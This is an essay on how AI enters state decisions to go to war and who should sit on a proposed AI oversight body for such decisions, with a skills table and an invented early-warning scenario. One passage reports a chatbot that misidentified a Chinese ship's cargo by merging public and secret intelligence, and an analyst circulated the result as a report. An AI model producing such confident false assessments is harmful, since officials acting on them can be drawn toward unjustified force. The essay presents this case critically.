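# Who should sit on an oversight body for AI-informed decisions to resort to force

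## Where AI enters a decision to resort to force

A state resorts to force when it decides to begin using armed force against another state or an armed group, in anything from a single air strike to a full-scale war. International law treats this decision separately from how the state fights afterwards. The law on resorting to force, called *jus ad bellum*, consists chiefly of the United Nations Charter's prohibition on force and the exceptions to it, the best known being self-defence. The law on fighting, called *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, governs matters such as whom soldiers may attack and how much harm to civilians they may risk.

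Artificial intelligence (AI) has a well-documented role in fighting wars, mostly in finding and ranking targets. Much less is public about its role in decisions to resort to force. *Computer says, “war”*, by the political scientists Erskine and Miller (2026), introduces a collection of research articles on these decisions and describes a move "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". One article in the collection proposes a standing body to oversee such decisions. Anyone choosing its members first needs to know where AI is used in the decision and what it does there.

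### The stages of a decision

Most decisions about going to war involve the same kinds of work, although governments differ in how they decide. In a crisis, the steps overlap or happen out of order.

AI first enters the decision during intelligence collection. Agencies intercept communications, buy or take satellite images and read public sources, and gather far more material than their staff can look at. AI can transcribe, translate, sort and flag this material. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, an international commission launched by the Dutch foreign ministry, lists several current examples. The Australian Army has worked with Microsoft on transcribing and analysing radio traffic, and China's Academy of Military Science built a language model called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama to gather and process intelligence.

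Analysts then assess what the material means. They might have to judge whether a neighbour's tanks are massing for an exercise or an invasion. A machine-learning system can compare the present pattern with past ones and estimate the chance of an attack, and a language model can draft the assessment. According to Erskine and Miller, the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested such prediction tools, with the contractors testing theirs on Taliban attacks. In a policy brief for *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection Erskine brought together in August 2025, Benjamin Zala of Monash University argued that governments should run risk assessments on AI in early-warning intelligence as well as in nuclear launch orders, and should limit what they use AI-assisted warnings for.

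Military staff prepare options that set out which forces to use, against what, and how the adversary would probably respond. AI can run simulations and narrow down a long list of plans. NATO already uses AI for war-gaming and simulation, according to GC REAIM. The danger at this stage is easy to miss because nobody sees the options that the software ranks too low to show. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on American practice, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems structure the choice before a human considers it.

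Government lawyers advise on whether the facts give the state a lawful ground for force. AI can search treaties and earlier state practice for them, and GC REAIM lists legal compliance review among the administrative uses of military AI. But AI probably affects legal advice more through the intelligence that lawyers rely on. A lawyer asked about self-defence against an expected attack relies on the intelligence assessment for the prediction of that attack, so an error in an AI prediction can enter the legal opinion even if no lawyer used an AI tool.

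A president, prime minister or cabinet then decides. A leader could question a chatbot directly, but AI is more likely to influence the decision through a written brief whose contents it shaped several levels below. Erskine and Miller point out that the US intelligence community has 18 organisations, many of them protective of their independence, and that each may build its own systems, so a president could face competing machine-generated assessments during a crisis.

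In some countries, including Germany, parliament must also approve a deployment; in others, the government may only inform it. Legislators usually work from a summary of the case for war and cannot inspect the underlying intelligence. Britain's House of Commons voted for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 after ministers had described weapons that turned out not to exist. That error arose without AI, but an AI-generated error would reach legislators in the same form, as a settled fact in a minister's speech.

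### Decision support and automated self-defence

Everything described so far is decision support, in which a system gives people predictions, assessments or recommendations, but people still act. Erskine and Miller distinguish this from automated self-defence, in which a government has in effect delegated the start of hostilities to a machine in some narrow setting. Their examples are automatic responses to cyber attacks and encounters between uncrewed underwater or aerial vehicles that escalate without anyone intending it.

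According to GC REAIM, more than 40 states have deployed small-scale automatic defences called close-in weapon systems since the 1980s. These ship-mounted guns are built for speed, and they detect and destroy incoming missiles without waiting for an order. An analyst describing Israel's missile defence told CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that when hundreds of drones and missiles arrive within a few hours, no human team can decide in time which ones to intercept and with what. A system that automatically responds by attacking another state is a harder case, because shooting down a missile already in flight does not start a war.

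The difference affects when oversight is possible. With decision support, people have hours, days or months to question an output. An automated response may take less than a second, so a committee can examine the system only before someone switches it on or after it has fired.

### Opacity and automation bias

Two properties of these systems, and of the people who use them, come up in nearly every argument about AI and war.

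Opacity means that nobody can readily trace why a system produced a given output. A machine-learning system adjusts a very large number of numerical values until its outputs fit its training data. Unlike the rules an engineer writes for an older kind of program, those values do not correspond to reasons a person can read. Suppose such a system puts the chance of an attack this week at 80 per cent. A minister could ask a human analyst which report changed the estimate, but asking the software may produce no answer, or a fluent explanation that does not match the calculation. Secrecy makes this worse because few outsiders may see the inputs either. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this combination of opacity and secrecy a "double black box".

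Language models, the technology behind chatbots, add another difficulty. They predict which words are likely to come next, and Erskine and Miller stress that nothing in this process aims at truth. On their account, a model that produces a false statement is still working as its makers designed it to.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it adequately. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be strongest where work is fast and where a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation. They add that people accept outputs more readily when these agree with what they already believed, so an official who expects an attack is less likely to question a warning of one. Opaque systems also take longer to check, and a crisis leaves little time for checking.

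### Four complications

Erskine and Miller organise the whole subject around four "complications" that they expect AI to bring to decisions on war.

The first is the displacement of human judgement. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response, depends on each side seeing the other as people who hesitate, feel fear and send signals, none of which software does. In one of Deeks's scenarios, an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot interpret a warning shot, and the encounter escalates into war. Decision-support software can have a milder form of this effect if officials accept its outputs without question, because the adversary then expects human caution when a calculation is determining the response.

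These systems also affect the people who rely on them, through automation bias and through deskilling, the loss of expertise that people no longer practise. Neil Renic and Karina Vold, who both contributed to the collection, disagree about how bad this is. Renic argues that decision-support systems keep leaders from developing the moral and political wisdom that a decision on war requires. Vold thinks the systems could improve strategic reasoning by ranking options and compensating for human weaknesses such as fatigue. Both could be right about different users. An officer who learned to assess a crisis before the software arrived can use it as Vold hopes, but it is less clear that an officer who has never worked without it can do the same.

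The third complication concerns legitimacy. Other states and a government's own citizens expect it to explain why it went to war. If an opaque system supplied much of the reasoning, the government may be unable to explain the decision fully, even if it wants to. Sarah Logan, another contributor, notes that bureaucracies normally produce documents, such as records of meetings, which investigators can later use to hold decision makers to account. AI may leave gaps in those records. She proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, which allow investigators to assign accountability without a complete internal record.

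The fourth complication is that AI changes organisations as well as individuals. Erskine and Jenny Davis argue that a state which embeds these systems throughout its structure may become worse at institutional learning, and so less responsive to foreign criticism and international norms of restraint. Other contributors highlight the role of "integrators", who fit a system into an organisation's work and so connect its developers with its users. These organisational changes may be the hardest complication for an outsider to detect, because no single output is wrong and the chain of command looks the same on paper.

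These arguments are about what is likely to happen, and they draw mainly on theory, history and experience with AI in other fields. The exception is an experiment by Paul Lushenko on what leads US military officers to trust AI in strategic decisions.

### What is publicly known by late 2026

In September 2025 GC REAIM found no apparent examples of AI systems fielded for regular decision-making at the level of national strategy, which it took to include decisions to start or end hostilities. It did find interest in such tools. The nearest uses in its survey were only distantly related to a decision on war, such as the British defence ministry's use of Palantir's AI to support its 2025 Strategic Defence Review.

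The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 produced far more evidence, nearly all of it about targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and intelligence software. US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Such tools flagged potential targets for commanders, according to sources cited in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that humans make the decisions and that AI "is not making lethal decisions".

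All of this concerns how the war was fought. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that they do not address whether more strikes lead to strategic success. They have even less to do with the decision whether to fight at all.

Some reports describe uses closer to war planning. The Jerusalem Post's *America’s algorithmic edge in Operation Epic Fury*, an opinion article relaying accounts in the Wall Street Journal and elsewhere, described Central Command using Claude to run "what-if" scenarios during the strikes. CBS News reported that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in areas that included nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Planners may have run similar scenarios before 28 February, and the results may have reached the president, but this is inference.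 None of these reports describes AI being used in the deliberation over whether to attack Iran.

The public case in which AI came closest to causing a new use of force came to light in September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the Iran war. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays the CNN story, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard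 intelligence report, then sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the error.

The story rests on four unnamed sources, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. A defence official told Ornedo (2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

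If the account is accurate, AI entered at the assessment stage, through one analyst, and nobody asked it whether to use force against China. The familiar format then hid the software's part from the readers who had to act. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian summary of the CNN report, one source said that the error was not isolated in the intelligence community, and several said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. They are describing automation bias, though their impressions don't measure how common it is. An overseer who examined only the systems that a government had formally approved for strategic decisions might never have come across this chatbot. It is unclear whether it was a government product or a commercial one.

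Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable". They cite its spread in other fields, competition between states and the commercial interests of technology companies, but concede that the claim remains speculative. AI already contributes to the intelligence on which such decisions rest, but its use in the final deliberation remains undocumented.

### Why existing rules largely miss these systems

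International talks on military AI have dealt mainly with weapons. A UN group of government experts works on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and General Assembly resolution 78/241 of 2023 also concerns them. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023, led to a US-sponsored political declaration that 51 countries had signed by that November. According to Erskine and Miller, the declaration treats military AI as a matter of weapons systems and the relevant law as the law on the conduct of war.

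Several factors may explain why AI that informs decisions to resort to force receives less scrutiny than AI in weapons. A weapon does visible harm, whereas a system that summarises intelligence resembles office software and is often the same product that civilians use. Deliberations on war are secret, so outsiders rarely learn which tools officials consult. Governments are also reluctant to accept limits on how they make decisions that they regard as their sovereign right.

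International discussion of military AI has begun to extend beyond lethal autonomous weapons, although none of the documents described here binds a state. At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a "Blueprint for Action" that lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold of conflict among the risks of military AI and refers to the UN Charter. That December, in resolution 79/239, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. His report followed in June 2025 and included a summary of recommendations from Erskine's research project. GC REAIM's report of that September treated strategy as a separate category, which at least gave decisions to start hostilities a place in its classification.

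Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. The United States has pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of such decisions. Erskine and Miller doubt that this is enough, because a leader can be formally in charge but do little more than endorse what a machine produced.

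American policy has a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision-support systems. According to Lyngaas, the law sets no explicit limits on where commanders may use AI in the sequence that leads to a strike, but it makes them responsible for the result. The chief policy change of 2026, the AI Acceleration Strategy that Hegseth published in January, was meant to speed up adoption by removing barriers and to give AI to about three million military and civilian personnel at all classification levels. The government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce, according to intelligence experts quoted in *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a Hindustan Times article that also relays the CNN report.

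In section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to go further by extending Directive 3000.09 to decision support and requiring a named person to be accountable for each engagement and a human to review each AI-generated target. Their amendments are written for targeting, so these two safeguards would not cover an intelligence assessment that persuades a cabinet to go to war.

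## The proposal for an AI oversight body

Mitja Sienknecht of the European University Viadrina in Germany, a contributor to Erskine and Miller's collection, proposes a standing body to oversee these decisions. No such body is known to exist, so the case for it rests on argument. That argument starts from the moral claim that it is unacceptable for a state to use lethal violence in a way that leaves nobody to blame if the violence was wrong.

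### How a responsibility gap opens

In *Proxy Responsibility*, an article in the Australian Journal of International Affairs, Sienknecht (2024) argued that adding a machine to decisions on war and peace can create responsibility gaps, where a machine shaped a harmful decision and no person can fairly answer for the machine's part in it. Writers on AI usually trace the term to a 2004 article by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on language models in military decision-making, applies the term to teams of people and AI in which it is hard to tell who was responsible for what.

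An AI system cannot bear moral responsibility for its part in a decision to resort to force. Blame makes sense only for a moral agent, which in philosophy means anyone, good or bad, who can weigh reasons, understand what an action will probably cause and act on that understanding. Most adults are moral agents, but toddlers are not. Sienknecht assumes that AI systems are not moral agents either. A government can retrain or scrap a system that wrongly predicted an invasion, but it cannot sensibly blame the system for carelessness, because the system is not capable of taking care.

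Blaming the people around the machine is also difficult. In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* (2025), Sienknecht attributes this to the opacity of AI systems and the "problem of many hands", which arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that no one person seems responsible. Suppose a system puts the chance of an attack at 80 per cent, the government strikes first, and the neighbour's tanks turn out to have been on exercise. A developer had chosen training data with few exercises in it, a contractor had connected the system to a new source of satellite images, an analyst had copied the figure into a brief without its caveats, and a minister had read the brief. Each of them may have acted reasonably given what they knew. Because the system is opaque, investigators may never establish which contribution produced the 80 per cent. Sienknecht calls the result a "socio-technical"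 responsibility gap, since it comes from people and software together.

*Uncovering the gap* (2025), an article in the journal AI and Ethics, argues that the supposed AI gap reduces to one of two older problems. One is the problem of many hands, in which nobody can trace a large organisation's decision to one person. The other is collective agency, the question of whether an organisation as a whole can bear responsibility. This objection weakens Sienknecht's proposal only slightly, because she already relies on the problem of many hands. If the objection is right, though, the body would need members who can reconstruct how a model's output passed through an organisation, as well as members who can examine the model.

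### From a web of relationships to a body

Sienknecht proposes to fill the gap with proxy responsibility, in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another that cannot bear it. Similarly, a parent pays for a window that a small child broke. The child is too young to blame, but the neighbour can still hold someone responsible.

In the 2024 article, Sienknecht looked for the proxies across the political, military and economic systems around the AI, and expected to find different layers of responsibility there. For example, a company might answer for how it trained a model, an intelligence agency for how its analysts used the output, and a minister for acting on it. She added that the more autonomy a machine has, the denser the web of proxy responsibility around it must be. One accountable official might be enough for a tool that sorts satellite images, but a system that could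 respond to a cyber attack on its own would need people who had accepted responsibility for its design, its settings and the decision to switch it on.

By June 2025 she wanted an institution to organise this web. Her paper for the British International Studies Association's conference, *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025), proposed dividing the decision process into compartments and adding an "AI department" to bring together the institutions involved. She reasoned that because several institutions usually shape a decision to use force, the problem is institutional and needs an institutional response. She conceded that "a substitute is never as good as the original", and promised to discuss the risks of her solution and possible safeguards.

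In the article that followed, *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht calls the institution an AI oversight body and argues that it "creates the preconditions necessary for attributing proxy responsibility to individuals". Individual people would therefore ultimately bear the responsibility. Erskine and Miller similarly summarise the proposal as a body that would advise and whose existence would create the conditions for "designated actors" to take responsibility. Decision-support systems attract less outside scrutiny than weapons do, which strengthens the case for putting people who will notice these systems close to the decision.

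### The design in the Australian report

Policy brief 4.3 in the report that Erskine prepared for the Australian Department of Defence in August 2025 contains the most concrete version of the design. Officials from the defence, foreign affairs, industry and home affairs departments discussed the project's draft recommendations with the researchers at a roundtable in July 2024, but the authors alone are responsible for the text.

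In the brief, Sienknecht recommends a body that would advise the groups involved in a decision to resort to force and offer them ethical guidance. She places it "at the nexus of the political, military, legal, and economic systems" and wants it to combine technical, political and ethical competence. It would be "horizontally integrated" into the structure of the military, with strong links to the political, legal and economic systems. She does not define "horizontally", but presumably means that the body would deal with the military's existing branches as equals, without commanding them or reporting up through them.

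Its members would be experts in civil society, law, ethics and technology, together with integrators, decision makers and developers.

The list includes no separate seat for a military officer or an intelligence analyst. "Decision makers" could cover a general or the head of an intelligence agency, but it could equally mean ministers and their advisers. Perhaps Sienknecht thought that a body inside the military could draw on the military knowledge around it. That assumption is risky, because officers outside the body have no say in its conclusions, and those who know most about a system may be the ones whose work the body has to question. The lack of a seat for an intelligence analyst is more serious, because AI's influence is best documented in intelligence work, and someone who has never written an intelligence assessment may not notice when a caveat has disappeared from one.

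The list also leaves out users, although it names developers and integrators. Sienknecht distinguishes these three groups in brief 4.2 of the same report, which she wrote with Maurice Chiodo and Dennis Müller. A minister is a user in a sense, but the person who types the question and reads the raw answer is generally much more junior. In the reported case of the Chinese ship, that person was an analyst.

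Sienknecht calls the body a mechanism for democratic oversight, but this is hard to reconcile with its position inside the military. She lists no legislators among its members, and the brief does not require the body to report to parliament or the public. The civil society experts are the closest thing to outside representation. Decision makers would sit on the body that scrutinises their own decisions, which would weaken its independence. The brief also leaves open how many seats each group should have, who appoints the members, which secrets they may see and what happens when a government rejects their advice.

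Sienknecht also recommends an international ban on fully autonomous weapons with no human in the loop. The oversight body she proposes is therefore meant mainly for decisions in which a person still has the final word but software has influenced what that person believes.

### Whether advisers can bear responsibility

It is normally unfair to blame people for an outcome they had no power to prevent. If an advisory body warns a cabinet that an AI assessment is unreliable, and the cabinet goes to war based on that assessment anyway, the advisers have done nothing wrong. The comparison with parents fails here. We hold parents responsible for what their small children do partly because parents can supervise them, but an adviser cannot stop the AI or the cabinet.

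Advisers are responsible for their advice. A lawyer who writes a careless opinion is at fault for the opinion, even though the client decides what to do with it. Likewise, members who vouched for a system they had never tested would deserve blame for doing so. But this ordinary responsibility for one's own work covers only the quality of the advice, not the machine's contribution to the war. If proxy responsibility means that the members answer for that contribution, an advisory body is the wrong place for it. It would turn the members into scapegoats, and competent people would have good reason to refuse a seat.

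Sienknecht's phrase about creating "preconditions" suggests a better interpretation, in which the body assigns responsibility to other people rather than bearing it itself. Before any crisis, it would establish who is responsible for the training data, for the system's settings and for interpreting its output. Each person would accept the role in advance and receive the information and authority it requires. During a crisis, the body would tell the minister how far to trust a particular estimate, so a minister who ignored a warning could not later claim ignorance. Other recommendations in Erskine's collection are consistent with this interpretation. Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht ask for clear rules on who is accountable when something goes wrong and for minimum standards on the responsibilities of developers and integrators. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, who work on engineering at the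 Australian National University, want governments to document what the system and the people working alongside it each do, and to make sure its users understand the division.

The opacity of AI systems limits how much even a well-informed body could clarify. The body could establish that an analyst was responsible for relying on the 80 per cent figure, and it could find out whether the system had performed well in earlier tests. But it might still be unable to explain why the system produced a figure of 80 per cent rather than 30.

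Advice can also become a formality. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that human oversight of AI in targeting already has. They say a human is nominally in the loop, but incentives, automation bias, geopolitical pressure, political resistance to accountability and the opacity of the systems undermine the oversight. A cabinet close to war is under at least as much pressure. For advice to have any effect there, the body's members would need to see the AI output and the evidence behind it before the decision, and to put objections in writing to the people deciding, neither of which is guaranteed by advisory status.

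A stronger remedy would be to let the body block a decision until it was satisfied. Its members would then have power to match their responsibility, but a handful of unelected experts could prevent an elected government from defending the country. They could also do harm by being slow. Osonde Osoba, who studies AI governance, describes a hypothetical case in Erskine's collection in which inefficient procedures for responsible AI slow a state's decisions and so weaken its ability to deter an attack. His scenario supports finishing most of the scrutiny in peacetime, when the body can test systems and assign roles without holding up a decision. A short review may still be possible in a crisis, particularly when a government has been weighing military action for weeks.

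### Whether leaders could hide behind it

Erskine warns of a related danger, the "risk of misplaced responsibility", which is the mistaken belief that political and military leaders are no longer responsible for exercising restraint once they rely on AI. In their joint article, Erskine and Miller link this belief to the human-like manner of recent systems. A leader who mistakes a chatbot's fluent answer for considered judgement may come to think that the chatbot can share the blame, which lets the leader "off the moral hook". Erskine replies that present systems are tools, and that responsibility for a decision on war stays with the state and its political and military leaders, however much software they used.

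Even if Erskine is right that leaders have to answer for the war, there may still be a reason to appoint proxies. Her position does not settle how much those leaders deserve blame for trusting a particular estimate, or what the developer, the integrator and the analyst each have to answer for. American defence policy already contains a less specific version of her position. According to the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the Pentagon adopted a principle in 2020 that human beings should "remain responsible" for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of its AI systems, but "human beings" could be almost anyone in the department.

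Deeks argues in her brief for Erskine's collection that a state that wrongly uses force because of an AI error has probably broken the international law on resorting to force, unless it made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or the circumstances legally excuse an otherwise wrongful act. Whether a mistake was reasonable presumably depends in part on what the government knew about the system. A written warning from an oversight body would make it much harder to claim that nobody could have known. A body that gave such warnings would support Erskine's position, because it would make the leaders' responsibility harder to deny.

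The same body could also help a government deflect responsibility for its decision. A prime minister who had received a favourable opinion could tell parliament that independent experts had checked the AI and found no fault with it. Erskine and Davis observe in their own brief that AI outputs are easy to document, so an organisation can point to them afterwards as the deciding factor. It could use a favourable opinion in the same way, and more persuasively, because respected people had signed it.

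Some evidence from outside defence suggests that committees can serve this purpose. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2026), an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, reports that many organisations first respond to questions about AI oversight by saying "We have a committee". These committees typically include people from information technology, legal, compliance, operations and senior management. This is one person's impression of civilian organisations, so it doesn't show how a defence ministry would behave, but it does describe a recognisable habit of naming a group when asked who is responsible.

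For this reason the body's terms of reference matter as much as its membership. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the moral burden of using force must stay with the people who decide when and how to use it, and that leaders must not treat AI as a substitute for conscience. Filler adds that refusing to use AI also carries moral risk where it could reasonably reduce harm to civilians or protect friendly forces. Always advising against AI would therefore not be a safe default for the body. It would do better to report which systems it tested, which errors it found and what it could not check than to give verdicts such as "approved". The leader would then sign a separate record of the decision. A determined politician could still misrepresent the advice, but a later inquiry would have both documents.

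### A regulator or a challenge function

An independent safety regulator would sit outside the armed forces and have legal power to forbid the use of a system until it met a standard, much as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft. It could fairly be held responsible for the certificates it issued, because it could withhold them. It might also be able to place duties on technology companies, which Erskine and Miller consider crucial but difficult to regulate. Such a regulator would be well suited to carry out the risk assessment that Assaad and Williams recommend, in which trained experts formally examine a decision-support system and decide in advance which changes to it should trigger a new assessment. An outside regulator could also obtain records that governments would otherwise withhold. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues, in the context of autonomous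 attacks, that a state can satisfy the international rules on legal responsibility without ever showing the record of who authorised the system to its legislature, an independent body or the public. But a regulator that certifies software before use cannot tell a cabinet whether a particular warning is sound. Its staff would be mostly engineers and safety specialists, with fewer people able to judge an adversary's intentions. Governments would also have to give it access to secret systems, and many would prefer to exempt national security altogether. One brief in Erskine's collection urges Australia not to make "wholesale exceptions" for that sector in its discussions on AI safety.

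A challenge function is a more modest arrangement, in which some government officials have the job of disputing their colleagues' conclusions. Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo recommends one in his brief for Erskine's collection. He would place it within Australia's net assessment work, which compares the country's military position with that of its potential adversaries, and focus it on AI-enabled intelligence analysis and how analysts work with the software. He wants agencies to build the habit of questioning AI output before a crisis begins, and to train analysts to resist groupthink that the software reinforces. The regular red-team exercises that Osoba recommends, in which a group looks for weaknesses, would fit the same arrangement. The challengers already have security clearances and know how assessments are written, so they could question a figure on the day it appeared.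 They would also supply the intelligence experience that Sienknecht's list lacks. However, they would be criticising the work of people who may influence their careers, and a minister could ignore them without anyone outside government finding out. Heng's proposal is meant to stop bad assessments from reaching the minister, and it offers much less help to a parliament that wants to know afterwards who was responsible for one.

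## Working out which skills the body needs

Sienknecht lists members by profession without saying what work each would do. It is safer to define the work first. Whoever chooses the members can decide when the body will act, write down the questions it must answer at that point, and then look for people who could answer them.

A person has the right skill for a question if they would recognise a wrong answer to it. For example, if a vendor claims that its warning system is 95 per cent accurate, a statistician is more likely than most people to ask whether the vendor measured this on the same data it used to build the system, because that would make the figure nearly worthless.

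The questions below come from policy proposals and from reasoning about how these systems could fail.

### Before, during and after a crisis

Before a crisis, members have months to test a system, read the contract and tell the ministry which uses they would advise against. An advisory body has no formal power to approve a system, but a ministry can agree not to rely on one until the body has reported on it. In the United States, this early work might be the only formal check, given the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways identify in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Members would also have to look for tools that nobody had submitted to them, such as the chatbot in the reported case of the Chinese ship.

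During a crisis, members have days or hours to assess a single output. By then it is too late to learn how the system works in general. They have to tell ministers whether this particular warning deserves the weight officials are giving it.

Automated self-defence leaves no time for advice during a crisis, but members can review any crisis afterwards. They should look at false alarms and ignored warnings as well as wars, because a warning that ministers ignored may contain the same fault as one they believed.

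These jobs suit different people. Someone who excels at running a three-month test may be poor at advising a minister who wants an answer the same day, and neither skill makes a person good at finding out who altered a document two years ago.

### The questions and the skills they call for

The table lists the main questions for each period. It counts skills and not people, so one member could cover several rows.

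| When the body acts | Question it must answer | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before a crisis | Which AI tools do analysts and planners use, including any that nobody approved? | Intelligence practice, software auditing |
| | What data did the developers use, and how did the system perform on data it had not seen? | Machine learning, statistics |
| | Does the contract let the government inspect the data, the training and the known limits? | Procurement law, machine learning |
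| | Which languages, places and kinds of event does the data cover poorly? | Regional and language expertise |
| | How does the system behave when connected to other systems, including those of allies? | Systems integration |
| | What may officials use the output for, and how many false alarms can they tolerate? | Strategy, political and ethical judgement |
| During a crisis | Has the system or its supply of data changed since the last test? | Systems integration |
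| | Does the output mean what the written brief claims? | Statistics |
| | How many independent sources support the warning? | Intelligence analysis |
| | Could the adversary's forces be doing something other than preparing to attack? | Military operations |
| | Could the adversary be reacting to something we did? | Diplomacy, regional expertise |
| | Would the facts, if true, give a lawful ground for force? | International law |
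| After a crisis | What did the system produce, and who changed it on the way to ministers? | Investigation, record-keeping |
| | Would different data have changed the output? | Machine learning |
| | Was any mistake a reasonable one, given what the government knew? | International law |
| | Which rule or routine should change, and who can change it? | Public administration |

Several of these questions come from briefs in Erskine's collection. Deeks wants contracts to give the defence department a clear view of a system's data, training and limitations. Without such terms, a statistician on the body might have nothing to examine, so the procurement lawyer has to do their work first. Deeks also recommends testing how the AI systems of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) interact in cooperative and adversarial settings. Two systems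 that each passed their own tests could still produce an error together.

The question about languages draws on Logan's work on language models in intelligence. She argues that agencies cannot easily collect enough text to build their own models, and that they struggle to check a vendor's training data for credibility or outside interference. Much of that data comes from the internet and is in English. A machine-learning engineer can measure how much of the text is in another language, but judging what the missing text would have contained requires knowledge of the country.

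Ethics is harder to place in the table. Sienknecht wants ethical competence on the body, and deciding how many false alarms to tolerate is partly an ethical question because it means weighing the victims of a mistaken strike against the victims of a missed attack. An ethicist can explain what is at stake, but elected leaders still have to make the choice, and they should make it before a crisis, when they have no particular enemy in mind.

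### An invented warning

In a hypothetical case, a government uses a machine-learning system to watch a hostile neighbour. The system combines satellite images, intercepted communications and rail traffic records. Every six hours it produces a score between 0 and 1 for an imminent attack, which its makers define as one within seven days. Overnight the score rises from 0.30 to 0.85. An analyst writes in the morning brief that there is an 85 per cent chance of attack. Ministers meet at noon, consider destroying the neighbour's missile launchers before it can use them, and give the oversight body until evening to comment on the warning.

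A statistician would ask how often an attack followed when the system gave similar scores in the past. The makers may have designed the score only to rank days from calm to dangerous, in which case 0.85 does not mean an 85 per cent chance of an attack. Even a score designed as a probability needs checking against how rare attacks are, and the technical members would do that calculation. Without a statistician, ministers would probably read the score as a percentage chance of an attack, even though nobody had calculated one.

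An integrator would ask what had changed since the last test. Suppose the contractor switched in the spring to a satellite company with sharper images, and the software now counts vehicles it used to miss. The same depots would look fuller even if no more vehicles had arrived. The statistician could easily overlook this, because last year's test results were sound at the time.

An intelligence analyst would check whether the system's evidence came from independent sources. The system may have counted an intercepted order to move fuel, the rail bookings that followed and a news report based on a leak of the order as three separate signs of an attack, even though all three stem from one order. The analyst would also ask whether the neighbour meant the order to be intercepted. Without a member who had done this kind of work, the body could mistake one piece of evidence for several.

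A military officer would check whether ammunition, fuel and medical units had moved up behind the tanks. An army about to cross a border usually needs these close behind it, so if they have not moved, the tanks may be on exercise. Engineers could confirm that the software had counted every tank correctly and still not notice that there were no field hospitals.

A diplomat or regional specialist would ask what their own government had done the week before. If it had called up reservists, the neighbour might be preparing to defend itself. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who write about nuclear crises in Erskine's collection, use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear that one's own actions helped to cause. They think AI could help leaders see this by finding patterns that analysts overlook. In the invented case,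 though, the score measures only the danger of attack. Without someone to point out that the neighbour may be afraid, the government could start the war it was trying to prevent.

A lawyer would set the score aside and ask which facts support a claim of self-defence. Erskine warns of a "risk of predicted permissibility", in which a decision-support system gives a single answer, with unwarranted certainty, to legal questions about force that are complex and open to dispute. Without a lawyer present, ministers might treat a score of 0.85 as sufficient legal grounds for using force.

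Some of these answers depend on others. The officer's reading of the troop movements changes if the integrator finds that the software is overcounting vehicles, and the lawyer can't say much until the analyst has counted the sources. A conversation among the six people would therefore be more useful than separate written opinions.

The warning could also be right. If all of these questions get reassuring answers, the body should tell ministers that it found no fault. Ministers will soon stop listening to members who object to every warning, and those members may dismiss one that is real.

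### Domain experts or technicians

Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, has made the fullest case for putting subject experts rather than software experts at the centre of such decisions. She calls this arrangement "experts-in-the-loop" in her brief for Erskine's collection. It would make people such as high-ranking officers and intelligence specialists core decision makers wherever AI contributes to a decision about using force.

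Davis reasons that AI increases the volume of information, the speed of action and the scale of the effects. She argues that people therefore need deep knowledge of the subject to interpret the information, deliberate about what to do and think seriously about the outcomes. She compares her approach with two alternatives, full automation and "technicians-in-the-loop", in which the people involved have mainly technical skills, and finds both inadequate for decisions on force. She recommends that governments prohibit full automation of these decisions. The experts she proposes would receive basic technical training to understand the logic of AI, as well as continued training and assessment in their own subject.

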